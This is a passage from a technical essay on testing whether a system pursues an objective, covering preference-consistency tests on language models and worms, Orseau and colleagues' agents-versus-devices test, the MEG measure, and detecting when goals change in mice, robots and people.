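Consistency depended on how the choices were presented. When the researchers wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", the budgets stayed the same but the average CCEI fell to 0.698 for money shared with a stranger and to about 0.9 for the other goods. It also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when the model had to pick from 11 options on each budget line. People's consistency fell too, but by less. Some of the fall with 11 options may come from the test itself. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a utility maximiser can violate GARP when goods come only in whole units, and a list of options creates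 a similar problem because the cheaper bundle may not be on it.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same kind of budget task to GPT-4o and three other models. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the consistency of 39 models with that of randomised datasets. Seven models were more consistent than 95 per cent of the random datasets, compared with about two expected by chance. Thirty were not more consistent than even 90 per cent of them.

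In studies from 2026, models' choices were consistent in some settings and contradictory in others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, and one utility ranking per model and topic predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments that differed in return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

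Contradictions are easier to find when researchers ask for numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge other people's preferences, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Models can also contradict their own choices. A forum post, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports that across 25,920 calls, four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one.

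These results depend partly on what the tester counts as one chooser. The theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that results for language models vary with the prompt, the version and the subject. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were nearly consistent under one wording of prices, so a tester who used only that wording would attribute to it a utility function that may not fit its choices under the other wording.

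### Consistency without calculation

A chooser can pass every consistency test without calculating utility. The consistent shopper spent 2 on apples and 2 on oranges both times. Always splitting the budget equally between the two fruits maximises the number of apples times the number of oranges, whatever the prices, but a shopper can follow this rule without multiplying anything or comparing bundles.

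Katzen and colleagues found that a rule almost as simple would be enough to keep the worm's choices consistent. They proved that choices cannot violate GARP if the share of swallows in one food never falls as that food becomes relatively denser. The worm could follow such a rule by bending its head further towards the side with the better food. The fitted curve rose steadily, which also explains why the predicted worms did so well on the 11 budgets.

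The researchers also tested whether AWC, a pair of neurons that respond to food, represents utility. Its activity did not track the utility of what the worm ate, or any other measure of value they tried. The worm has 11 other pairs of neurons that sense food, so other neurons might still represent utility, but the worm's choices can be consistent without such a representation.

Even if a chooser calculates, its choices may not reveal which problem it is solving. One shopper might maximise utility within a fixed budget, while another minimises spending for a fixed level of utility. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) shows that the same datasets are compatible with both.

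### Tastes that change

A chooser who optimises perfectly each time, but for different objectives, can also make inconsistent choices. The contradictory shopper spent a fifth of the budget on apples in the first purchase and four fifths in the second. The first purchase is the best available if utility is apples^0.2 × oranges^0.8, and the second is the best available if the exponents are swapped. A shopper whose tastes changed this way between purchases would have wasted nothing either time, and the CCEI of 0.8 would reflect only the change in tastes.

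Tastes can change with experience. Worms that had spent a day with both foods preferred the high-quality one more strongly than other worms did, so a record of one worm's choices during training could contain contradictions even if every choice suited its tastes at the time. But a tester who lets tastes change after every choice can never find a violation, because a single choice always passes the test. The tester therefore has to specify a period in which tastes stay fixed, and finding out when they changed is a separate problem.

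## Testing whether the objective predicts behaviour better than its rivals

A shopper who always spends half the budget on each of two fruits passes every consistency test, but an observer could predict the purchases from that habit alone, without mentioning utility. An objective helps to explain behaviour only if it predicts more than such simple accounts do, or predicts as much with a shorter description. To check this, a tester can work out what the system would probably do if it were optimising the objective, do the same for a rival description, and see which makes the recorded behaviour more probable.

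### Dennett's stances

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires physics. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a person playing chess against a computer might predict that it will not take a knight because it would then lose a rook.

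Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs. He applies the strategy to people, clams and thermostats. It even works to some extent for lightning, which an electrician described to him as looking for the best way to the ground and sometimes getting tricked into a second-best path. Because the strategy has some success even with lightning, a tester needs to know how much better it predicts behaviour than the alternatives do.

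In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this comparison for three examples from Dennett's later work. A falling stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain the shape of that path, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The claim about prediction from the first section therefore fits the network well, even if the network does none of the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser.

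### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn these informal comparisons into a calculation. At each step the system receives an input and takes an action. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each action directly from what has happened so far. An agent is a rule derived from a goal by working out the best actions in each situation, then assuming that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

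The tester does not know which device or which goal to consider, so the calculation averages over all the candidates in each class, with prior weights that add up to one:

*M*(device) = Σ (weight of device) × (probability it gives the outputs),

*M*(agent) = Σ (weight of goal) × (probability an agent with that goal gives the outputs).

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

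P(agent | record) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

To test this, the researchers moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent class has four goals, one for each balloon. The devices respond only to the kind of square in front of the triangle and to its last move. There are six kinds of square and four moves, which makes 24 possible contexts.

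Both classes update their predictions as the record grows. If the triangle has been in a context *n* times and made a certain move on *k* of them, the devices together assign that move a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4) the next time. If *k* of the triangle's *n* moves so far were among the best for a goal, the agents with that goal assign a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to its next move also being among the best. Both formulas come from treating all error rates as equally likely at the start.

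Suppose the triangle walks round a two-by-two block of empty squares for 25 steps. It meets only four contexts and always responds to each the same way. For a context that it meets six times, the device class gives its six moves there a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84. The whole path has a probability of about one in 71 million, compared with about one in 10¹⁵ under random guessing.

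The results below are negative log likelihoods, in nats, so a lower number means the description gave the path a higher probability. The difference between the two columns gives the odds.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
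| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The odds are stronger for the wasteful path than for the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon at the end of the wasteful path is hard to reach, which makes up for the extra steps. The longer record also provides more evidence. The odds therefore measure how confident an observer should be that the system is pursuing one of the goals, but not how well it pursues that goal, for which the error rate ε is a better guide.

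The random path shows that the winning description may still be a poor one. Guessing each move at random would take 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, fewer than either class needed. If the tester added random guessing as a third hypothesis and gave all three the same prior, random guessing would have a posterior probability of 95 per cent.

Someone who has named the objective in advance needs only one goal in the agent class. This saves up to ln 4 = 1.4 nats, because the prior no longer has to cover four balloons. The prior between the classes matters as well. If only one system in a thousand like this one were an agent, odds of 940 to 1 from the direct path would leave the question roughly even. (The model also has a version in which the goal can change partway through a path, but these four results assume a single goal.)

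### How the choice of rivals affects the result

The results depend heavily on which goals and devices the tester allows. In another trial the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device class predicted its path much better, at 20.1 nats against 45.6. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might say such a system "wants to avoid walls", but argue that the simple rule makes the goal unnecessary. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals tested, so the calculation shows only that a device predicts the path better than goals involving balloons do.

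Adding goals carelessly can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the tester adds a fifth goal that values every outcome equally, so that all four moves are always equally good and each has a probability of a quarter. Describing the random path as an agent's behaviour would then take at most 138.6 + ln 5 = 140.2 nats, compared with 141.6 for a device. The test would favour an agent by about four to one, even though the system chose its moves at random.

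The device class matters just as much. These devices have no information about their position on the grid, so they cannot predict a turn in the middle of an open room. A device with a table listing the move for each square could predict it, but the tester would have to penalise that device for the length of its table.

Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable device, halving a device's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. Such a device could contain a goal and a planner. Describing an agent as a device would take only a fixed number of extra bits, whatever the goal, so the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed a fixed limit, however long the record. They suggest reducing this effect with a speed prior, which also penalises devices for the time they take to run.

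But this comparison doesn't penalise agents for their planning, so a heavy penalty on devices could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose, as an example, penalising each goal by twice its length. In the maze of 100 squares from an earlier section, this would raise the penalty for naming the cheese's square from 7 bits to 14, and the penalty for a goal that lists a move for every square from 200 to 400. The change penalises contrived goals more, but the argument doesn't justify a factor of two in particular.

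The model of error is also crude because it makes every wrong move equally likely. A weak chess player rarely gives away a queen but often falls into a trap several moves deep. Such a player is clearly trying to win, and a good test should be able to detect this well before the player approaches perfection. The tester also has to know which actions are best. A computer can work this out for a small grid, but nobody knows perfect play in Go, the example that motivates the test, so this version can't be applied to it exactly.

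### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), also starts from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified if it helps to predict behaviour. It uses a different model of error, in which serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. The first section gave their result for a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

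An objective by itself does not say how skilled the system is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average payoff that a system could achieve and, for each one, take the most random policy that achieves it. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends assuming nothing beyond the stated constraint. In a Markov decision process, each of these policies is noisily rational, with probabilities proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the value of the action. The score is the accuracy of the best of these policies, relative to guessing at random:

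MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/number of actions)],

where π_β is the policy with rationality parameter β, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over the paths that the system actually produces.

An algorithm finds the best β as follows:

1. Start with a guess for β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find *Q* for every action. The value of each later situation is (1/β) ln Σ *e*^(β*Q*), a softened maximum that approaches the value of the best action as β grows.
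3. Compare the average payoff of the resulting policy with the system's own. Raise β if the system does better and lower it if the system does worse.
4. Repeat until the payoffs match.

Accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search cannot settle on a false one. For the mouse, with payoffs of +1 and −1, the calculation looks like this:

| β | Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Predicted payoff | Accuracy gained over guessing (nats) |
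|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.13 |

The best value is β = ln 2, where the predicted payoff equals the mouse's own average of 0.6. This gives the score of 0.19 nats from the first section. MacDermott and colleagues label the mouse's policy with a payoff of 0.8, but that is its chance of reaching the cheese. The last row shows that assuming too much skill predicts the mouse's behaviour worse than guessing does.

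Choosing β this way also makes the score independent of the payoffs' units. If the tester fixed β at 1, the mouse would score 0.17. Doubling both payoffs would then have the same effect as doubling β, so the score would fall to −0.13 even though the mouse's behaviour hadn't changed. MEG stays at 0.19 because the best β halves when the payoffs double.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. First, it does not change when the objective is multiplied by a non-zero number or has a constant added to it. Second, it is zero if the system's decisions cannot affect the objective. Third, it is zero for random behaviour and reaches its maximum when the system follows the only optimal policy. That maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, or 13.9 nats for ten moves with four options each, so raw scores from problems of different sizes are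 not comparable.

For a single named objective in a Markov decision process, any two policies with the same average payoff get the same MEG, however different their moves are. This follows from the algorithm, because the accuracy is always zero at β = 0 and its slope at every β depends on the system only through the average payoff. The score is the smallest departure from randomness that would achieve that payoff. It ranks better-than-random policies in the same order as the rescaled payoff score from the first section, but it adds a common unit for comparing different objectives on the same record.

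This measure compares the objective only with random choice, so it is a less demanding test than comparing agents with devices. A thermostat that keeps a room near 20 degrees would score well above zero, although its switching rule predicts its behaviour better than the objective does. For the mouse, the device description "move towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time" also gains 0.19 nats over guessing. To find out whether the objective predicts behaviour better than a device description does, a tester has to score both on the same record.

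With a limited record, the tester replaces the average in the definition with an average over the observed paths. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased. That is true for a fixed β, but choosing β to fit the record inflates the score. Suppose a mouse tosses a coin in each of ten trials and goes towards the cheese in seven. Its estimated score is 0.08 nats per trial, although its true score is zero. Such a mouse gets a positive score about three times out of four, since only an even split gives zero. Fitting β to one half of the record and scoring the other half would avoid the problem.

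### Beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further towards the cliff than its chosen move would take it. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

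The first experiment used a policy that was optimal except for random actions, and varied how often it acted at random. As the rate of random actions rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the reward fell from 2.4 nats to 0.2, and it was almost zero at higher rates. The experiment also used a small neural network trained to find whatever objective best predicted the behaviour. Its scores fell from 26.1 to 2.9 over the same range.

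The direction of these results is expected, but their sizes are surprising. A policy that took the best action for the reward at least 90 per cent of the time scored eleven times higher for a fitted objective than for the reward. This is probably because MEG assumes that a system rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas this policy was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Its falls lowered its average reward to a level that a much more erratic policy could match by being careful near the cliff, and the score depends only on that average. A system may therefore score low for an objective it is pursuing because its mistakes are not the kind MEG assumes.

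The second experiment is the one from the first section with a growing goal. The scores were:

| Goal squares | Score for the reward | Score for the fitted objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The reward's score halved overall but rose slightly at the last step. In the first row, the fitted objective scores lower than the reward. A perfect search would have found an objective at least as good as the reward if the network could represent it. The search can get stuck, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it gives only a lower bound.

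Easy goals score low even when a system performs perfectly. If only one of four moves reaches the goal, a system that always makes that move scores ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If two moves reach it, the most random perfect policy divides its choices equally between them, so perfect performance scores 0.69. With three, it scores 0.29. This applies Yudkowsky's calculation to moves, replacing the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of moves that are best. To measure how well the system did rather than how strong the evidence is, a tester can divide the system's score by that of an optimal policy, which gives 1 for perfect performance at any level of difficulty.

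### When every move is equally good

If all four moves reach the goal, the score and its maximum are both zero. Rajcic and Søgaard describe three cases of this kind as problems for behavioural definitions of goal-directedness.

The first case is the maze without cheese, where random wandering looks the same as searching. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, under an unqualified definition, any agent is directed at anything it cannot influence. In the second, a stone that craves cheese replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is again both random and optimal. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

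Proposition 3.3 of MacDermott and colleagues' paper, which covers objectives that a system cannot affect, gives the mouse in the first case a score of zero. If every policy earns the same payoff, the most random policy that earns it is uniform guessing, so the objective cannot predict behaviour better than guessing does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. This is correct, but a MEG score of zero means only that the record contains no evidence for the goal. The mouse may still be interested in cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Testing for that interest requires a maze that contains cheese.

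Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proposition may cover the stone too. They are less sure about the black hole, because that depends on what "affecting" the objective means. The mouse's moves lead to the black hole, so a causal diagram might include an arrow from the moves to the outcome, and Proposition 3.3 applies only if there is no such path. The reasoning behind the proposition still works, though, because all policies earn the same payoff, which makes the score zero however one draws the diagram. The score could be positive only if the objective also depended on something the mouse can change, such as how soon it falls in. The tester settles whether it does by stating the objective precisely.

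In another of their examples, which is harder to test, two mice look for the same cheese, and each can smell it and observe the other. If they are competing, the best move for one depends on how the other chooses, so the tester cannot work out what an optimal mouse would do without assuming something about its opponent. The tester can treat the second mouse as part of the maze and assume it keeps to its recorded habits. This works as long as those habits would stay the same if the first mouse behaved differently, but a real competitor would adapt.

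### Opposite goals, variables and situations

As the first section noted, a system that minimises an objective gets the same MEG as one that maximises it, because β can be negative. Orseau and colleagues' test has a milder form of the same weakness. Since ε can be anything up to 1, their agent class includes systems that almost always avoid the best move. If one of four moves is best and a system never makes it, the log loss in the long run is about ln 3 = 1.10 nats per move, compared with 1.39 for guessing. The goal of reaching a balloon therefore helps to predict a system that stays away from the balloon.

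MEG also depends on which variables the objective may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, and the tester searches over a wide enough range of objectives, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as with the move-matching reward. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the objective may refer only to whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possible objectives: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and not caring.

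Leaving out a variable can make the score too low. A mouse that runs straight to water may score close to zero if the tester records only cheese. Similarly, if a robot fetches whichever ball its owner names, no fixed preference between red and blue balls predicts its choices well, so the objective has to refer to the instruction too. Even an objective that predicts behaviour well may not be the system's final goal, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a means can score at least as high as the end it serves.

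The score also depends on which situations the system gets into. Suppose two mice follow the same rule on every square except the first, where one turns left and the other turns right. The shared rule leads straight to the cheese from the left and to no particular place from the right. The first mouse gets a high score and the second a low one, although they would behave identically if placed on the same square anywhere past the first. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the scores of two almost identical policies can differ by any amount in this way.

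For the same reason, an objective that predicts well in one set of situations may fail in another. In the mazes where Langosco and colleagues trained their simulated mouse, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" predicted the same moves, so either objective would have scored well. Rohin Shah commented that jbkjr's essay on Dennett's approach, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), understated how far the intentional stance falls short of what AI alignment needs. A tester who plans to rely on a prediction in new mazes has to check it there. MEG requires access to the environment in any case, because computing it involves running other policies there.

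Averaging can also hide changes over time. The mouse that wandered for 88 moves and then walked straight to the cheese in 12 gets one score for all 100 moves. If the objective counted only the number of moves, a mouse that took 100 moves because it made occasional mistakes throughout would get the same score.

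## Locating the time at which an objective is pursued

A system may optimise an objective for only part of a record. One general reason to expect this, given in *Defining optimization*, is that physical laws are often ergodic. Roughly, a system following such laws eventually spreads out over all the states it can reach, so it may behave like an optimiser for a while but cannot stay in a small target set forever. To find out when it starts and stops optimising, a tester has to score short stretches of behaviour, each containing enough evidence to be informative.

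### How much one choice can show

A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 does so 1.6 times as often as a mouse that tosses a coin, and goes the wrong way 0.4 times as often. Each correct choice therefore multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking cheese by 1.6, and each wrong choice multiplies them by 0.4. If the odds were even to begin with, one correct choice raises them only to 1.6 to 1. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises with each choice by

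0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19,

which is the mouse's score from earlier sections. Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100 = 4.6 nats, so they take about 24 independent choices on average. Luck matters too. Twenty-four choices give odds of 100 to 1 only if at least 20 of them are correct, which this mouse manages 46 per cent of the time.

A mouse that always made the best move would need only seven choices between two options, or four choices if one of four moves is best each time. But some choices provide no evidence, because the same move is best under every objective being considered. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow acknowledge in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* that a single decision may reveal nothing about which goal is active. The residual from an earlier section has a value at every instant, but a residual of zero shows only that the action was the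 best available, and a mouse choosing at random among four moves would also make the best one a quarter of the time.

### Choosing the window

Suppose a tester slides a window along the record and adds up the evidence inside it. A coin-tossing mouse loses 0.22 nats per choice on average under the hypothesis that it is seeking cheese. If the mouse was seeking cheese for *k* of the *n* choices in the window and tossing a coin for the rest, the total evidence averages

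0.19*k* − 0.22(*n* − *k*).

The average total is positive only if the number of cheese-seeking choices in the window, *k*, is more than about 54 per cent of the window's length, *n*. A window that exactly covers a bout of 24 cheese-seeking choices averages 4.6 nats. A window of 100 choices that contains the same bout averages −12.3 nats, or odds of more than 200,000 to 1 in favour of coin-tossing. A window of five choices can fit inside the bout, but it averages only 0.96 nats, or odds of 2.6 to 1 in favour of cheese-seeking.

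Longer windows also take longer to show a change. After the mouse stops seeking cheese, the total for the latest *n* choices stays positive on average until 46 per cent of those choices were made after the change. That takes about 11 choices with a window of 24, and 46 with a window of 100.

The tester could refit the rationality parameter β in each window. In the window of 100 choices, the best fit would then be a mouse that goes towards the cheese 57 per cent of the time, which gains about 1 nat over guessing. The bout would no longer count as evidence against cheese-seeking, but it would barely raise the score. Refitting also inflates the score, as the previous section showed, especially in short windows. A coin-tossing mouse gains between 0.5 and 0.6 nats per window on average, which is negligible when spread over 100 choices, but over five choices is about 0.12 nats per choice, more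 than half of the real mouse's score per choice.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total of the evidence instead of using a fixed window. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and signals a change when the total passes a threshold. The mouse in the earlier example wandered for 88 moves and then walked straight to the cheese in 12. Suppose that one of the four moves is best on every square, and that a wandering mouse makes it with probability 0.25 and a cheese-seeking mouse with probability 0.8. Each best move then multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking cheese by 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. Four steps of the final walk give odds of 105 to 1, so a test with a threshold below that would detect the change by move 92.

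A wandering mouse makes four best moves in a row once every 340 moves on average, so the test has more than a one in five chance of a false alarm in the first 88 moves. Raising the threshold to 10,000 to 1 would make false alarms rare, but the test would need eight steps and would usually miss bouts shorter than that.

### Allowing the goal to switch

Orseau and colleagues allow for changes by averaging over every possible sequence of goals. After each move *t*, they update the weight of each goal by Bayes' rule, then mix in a little of its starting weight:

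new weight = *t*/(*t* + 1) × updated weight + 1/(*t* + 1) × starting weight.

With four goals, each starting weight is a quarter. The rule redistributes a tenth of the total weight after move 9 and a hundredth after move 99. This keeps any goal's weight from falling to almost nothing, so a goal that has looked unlikely for a long time can recover quickly.

If the goal never switches, this flexibility adds at most ln(*t* + 1) to the log loss. After 100 moves that is 4.6 nats, as much evidence as the cheese-seeking mouse provides in 24 choices. Each actual switch between four goals adds at most ln(*t* + 1) + ln 4. Under the rule, the expected number of goal changes in 100 moves is about three, with nearly half of them in the first ten, so a late change needs more evidence than an early one.

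The system's skill, by contrast, stays fixed in this model. The switching rule did not combine well with the researchers' formula for averaging over error rates, so they ran it separately for 50 error rates between 0 and 1 and averaged the results. If a mouse improved with practice, no single error rate would fit it throughout.

Orseau and colleagues tried the rule on a path in which the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. As before, lower numbers mean better predictions:

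| Description | Negative log likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|
| Agent whose goal can switch | 30.3 |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with a single goal | 92.1 |

The path is hard to explain as the work of an agent with a single goal, because much of it leads the wrong way for any one balloon. The test favours a device by about a trillion to one if the agent cannot switch goals, but favours an agent by about 700 trillion to one if it can. The comparison is somewhat biased towards agents, since the devices could not switch rules partway through.

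### Goals that share a route

The researchers also tracked the probability of each goal along this path. Between steps 3 and 19, one balloon was clearly less likely to be the goal than the other three, but nothing yet distinguished those three. After the triangle turned away from its first target, the green balloon became clearly the most likely goal only once the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

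A simpler layout makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a corridor has balloon D at one end and a junction at the other, where one branch leads to A and another to B and C. The triangle starts near D, walks 20 moves to the junction, follows the branch towards A for ten moves, then turns round and heads for D. Assume that it makes the best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 1/30. The switching rule gives these probabilities, in per cent:

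| After move | What the triangle has just done | A | B and C, each | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Reached the junction | 33 | 33 | 0.05 |
| 21 | Entered the branch to A | 93 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 30 | Made its last move towards A | 99.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 31 | Taken one step back | 59 | 14 | 14 |
| 32 | Taken a second step back | 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 41 | Entered the corridor to D | 0.1 | 3 | 93 |

Each move towards the junction is 27 times as likely if the goal is A, B or C as if it is D. But it is equally likely for A, B and C, so these three stay tied however long the corridor is. Similarly, after the triangle turns round, two steps back are enough to show that it has abandoned A, but the tester needs nine more moves to learn that it is going to D. Without the switching rule, all 30 earlier moves would count in full against D, and A would stay ahead of D until the triangle had retraced them all.

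Later moves can also change how a tester interprets earlier ones. After seeing the triangle enter the corridor to D, the tester can infer that it was probably already heading there at move 31, because that explanation requires only one change of goal. But some changes cannot be dated. If a triangle switched its target from B to C while in the corridor, the tester could not tell from its moves when it switched, because both targets require the same moves there.

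### Change points in choices and movements

Aprem and Krishnamurthy (*Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, 2016) extend Afriat's consistency test to a chooser whose utility function changes once, at an unknown time. They assume that the change adds a fixed amount of utility for each unit of a good, because a test that allowed any change would be much easier to pass. For each possible date, they check whether a set of inequalities like Afriat's has a solution. If the data are noisy, they pick the date at which the inequalities need the least adjustment to have one.

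They applied this to a game that Yahoo and O'Reilly Media started in 2005, in which players traded imaginary shares in technologies and could see how many people were searching for each one. The researchers treated the search scores for two rival wireless technologies, Wi-Fi and WiMAX, as prices and the share prices as the quantities chosen. The data from 1 to 29 April failed the ordinary test, but the data from 1 to 17 April passed. The method placed the change on 18 April, which matched Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip. The smallest change that could explain the data raised the utility of WiMAX but not of Wi-Fi. A single match with a news event is modest evidence that the method works. In simulations, the researchers judged its performance comparable to a CUSUM test's, given that the CUSUM test used the true utility functions from before and after the change.

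Window length is also a problem for continuous movements. In *Human Motion Segmentation using Cost Weights Recovered from Inverse Optimal Control*, Lin, Bonnet and colleagues slide a fixed-width window along a recording of someone moving. In each window, they estimate the weights of several possible cost functions from the movement and look for changes in those weights.

In *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues use the data to set the width of the time window. They write down the conditions that an optimal movement must satisfy at each step, with two kinds of unknowns: the cost weights, and multipliers that account for how the present state affects costs after the window ends. They lengthen the window until only one set of weights, apart from an overall scale, satisfies all the conditions. If no set does, the window probably includes a change in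 the cost function. The method builds on *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018), which found that part of a trajectory can be enough to recover a cost function.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm whose cost weights changed after 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Counting equations suggests that three steps of perfect data could be enough to recover the weights, but the average window was 145 steps at the lowest noise level and 554 at the highest. The method still placed both changes within four steps of when they occurred. With an earlier fixed-window method, longer windows gave more accurate weights but could make the boundaries less accurate, the same trade-off as with the mouse.

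They then recorded six people doing squats. During a squat, the cost function that fitted the movement consisted almost entirely of joint acceleration. Between squats, joint power made up about a third of it. These changes separated the two phases with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy for each person, compared with an average of 82 per cent for the fixed-window method.

### Rewards that change in mice

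Ashwood and colleagues studied ten thirsty mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with water at one end point. They modelled an animal's reward as a weighted sum of "goal maps", each of which gives a value to every place in the labyrinth. The weights can drift slowly over time. In the fitted model, one map rewarded the water port and another rewarded the way home. Water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The model predicted new visits much better than models with a fixed reward did.

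The researchers achieved this precision by pooling visits. They selected 200 similar visits, fitted the model to 160 of them, and used the same weights for all visits at any given second. The estimate for each second can therefore draw on up to 160 choices, but the six-second figure describes the group, not any particular mouse. If each mouse had switched abruptly at a different time, the group's weights would still have changed gradually.

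Later models therefore allow abrupt switches between goals within a single record. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces the drifting weights with discrete goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is, since a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the water will probably look for something else. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network whose output depends on everything the animal has done so far.

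Sheng and colleagues first tested their model on simulated agents with a known reason for switching goals. Each agent headed for a goal but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The model's estimates followed this hidden build-up of frustration and changed sharply after repeated collisions. On the labyrinth data, the model found three goals, which the researchers call water, home and exploration. Its log-likelihood on new data was −0.65, against −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. If these are averages in nats per choice, as their size suggests, it gave each choice about 8 per cent more probability on average.

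The number of goals and switches still depends partly on the researchers. Sheng and colleagues' model predicted better with each goal they added, but they settled on three because the gains levelled off from four onwards and the task had two obvious goals besides exploration. They also penalised rapid switching. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when the reward can change over time, several rewards may fit the behaviour at every step, and assuming few switches helps to narrow them down.

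### Changes that leave the objective the same

A mouse that leaves the water port after drinking may not have changed its objective. The port in the labyrinth gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse that wanted only water would have gained nothing by staying there straight after a drink. A single objective that depends on the time since the last drink can explain both the drinking and the leaving. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) describes a way to infer a single reward that depends on history in this way.

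A tester can also mistake the effect of new information for a change of goal. Suppose a mouse looking for cheese finds the left arm of a maze empty and crosses to the right arm. A tester whose candidate goals are "left arm" and "right arm" will detect a switch, although the mouse was looking for cheese throughout. The change in the Yahoo game may have a similar explanation, since players who wanted to win throughout would have had reason to value WiMAX more highly after Intel's announcement. A tester can check for this by asking whether the system has just observed something that would change the best action under the original objective. Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows agents to learn about their surroundings, but in their experiments they calculate the best moves from a complete map.

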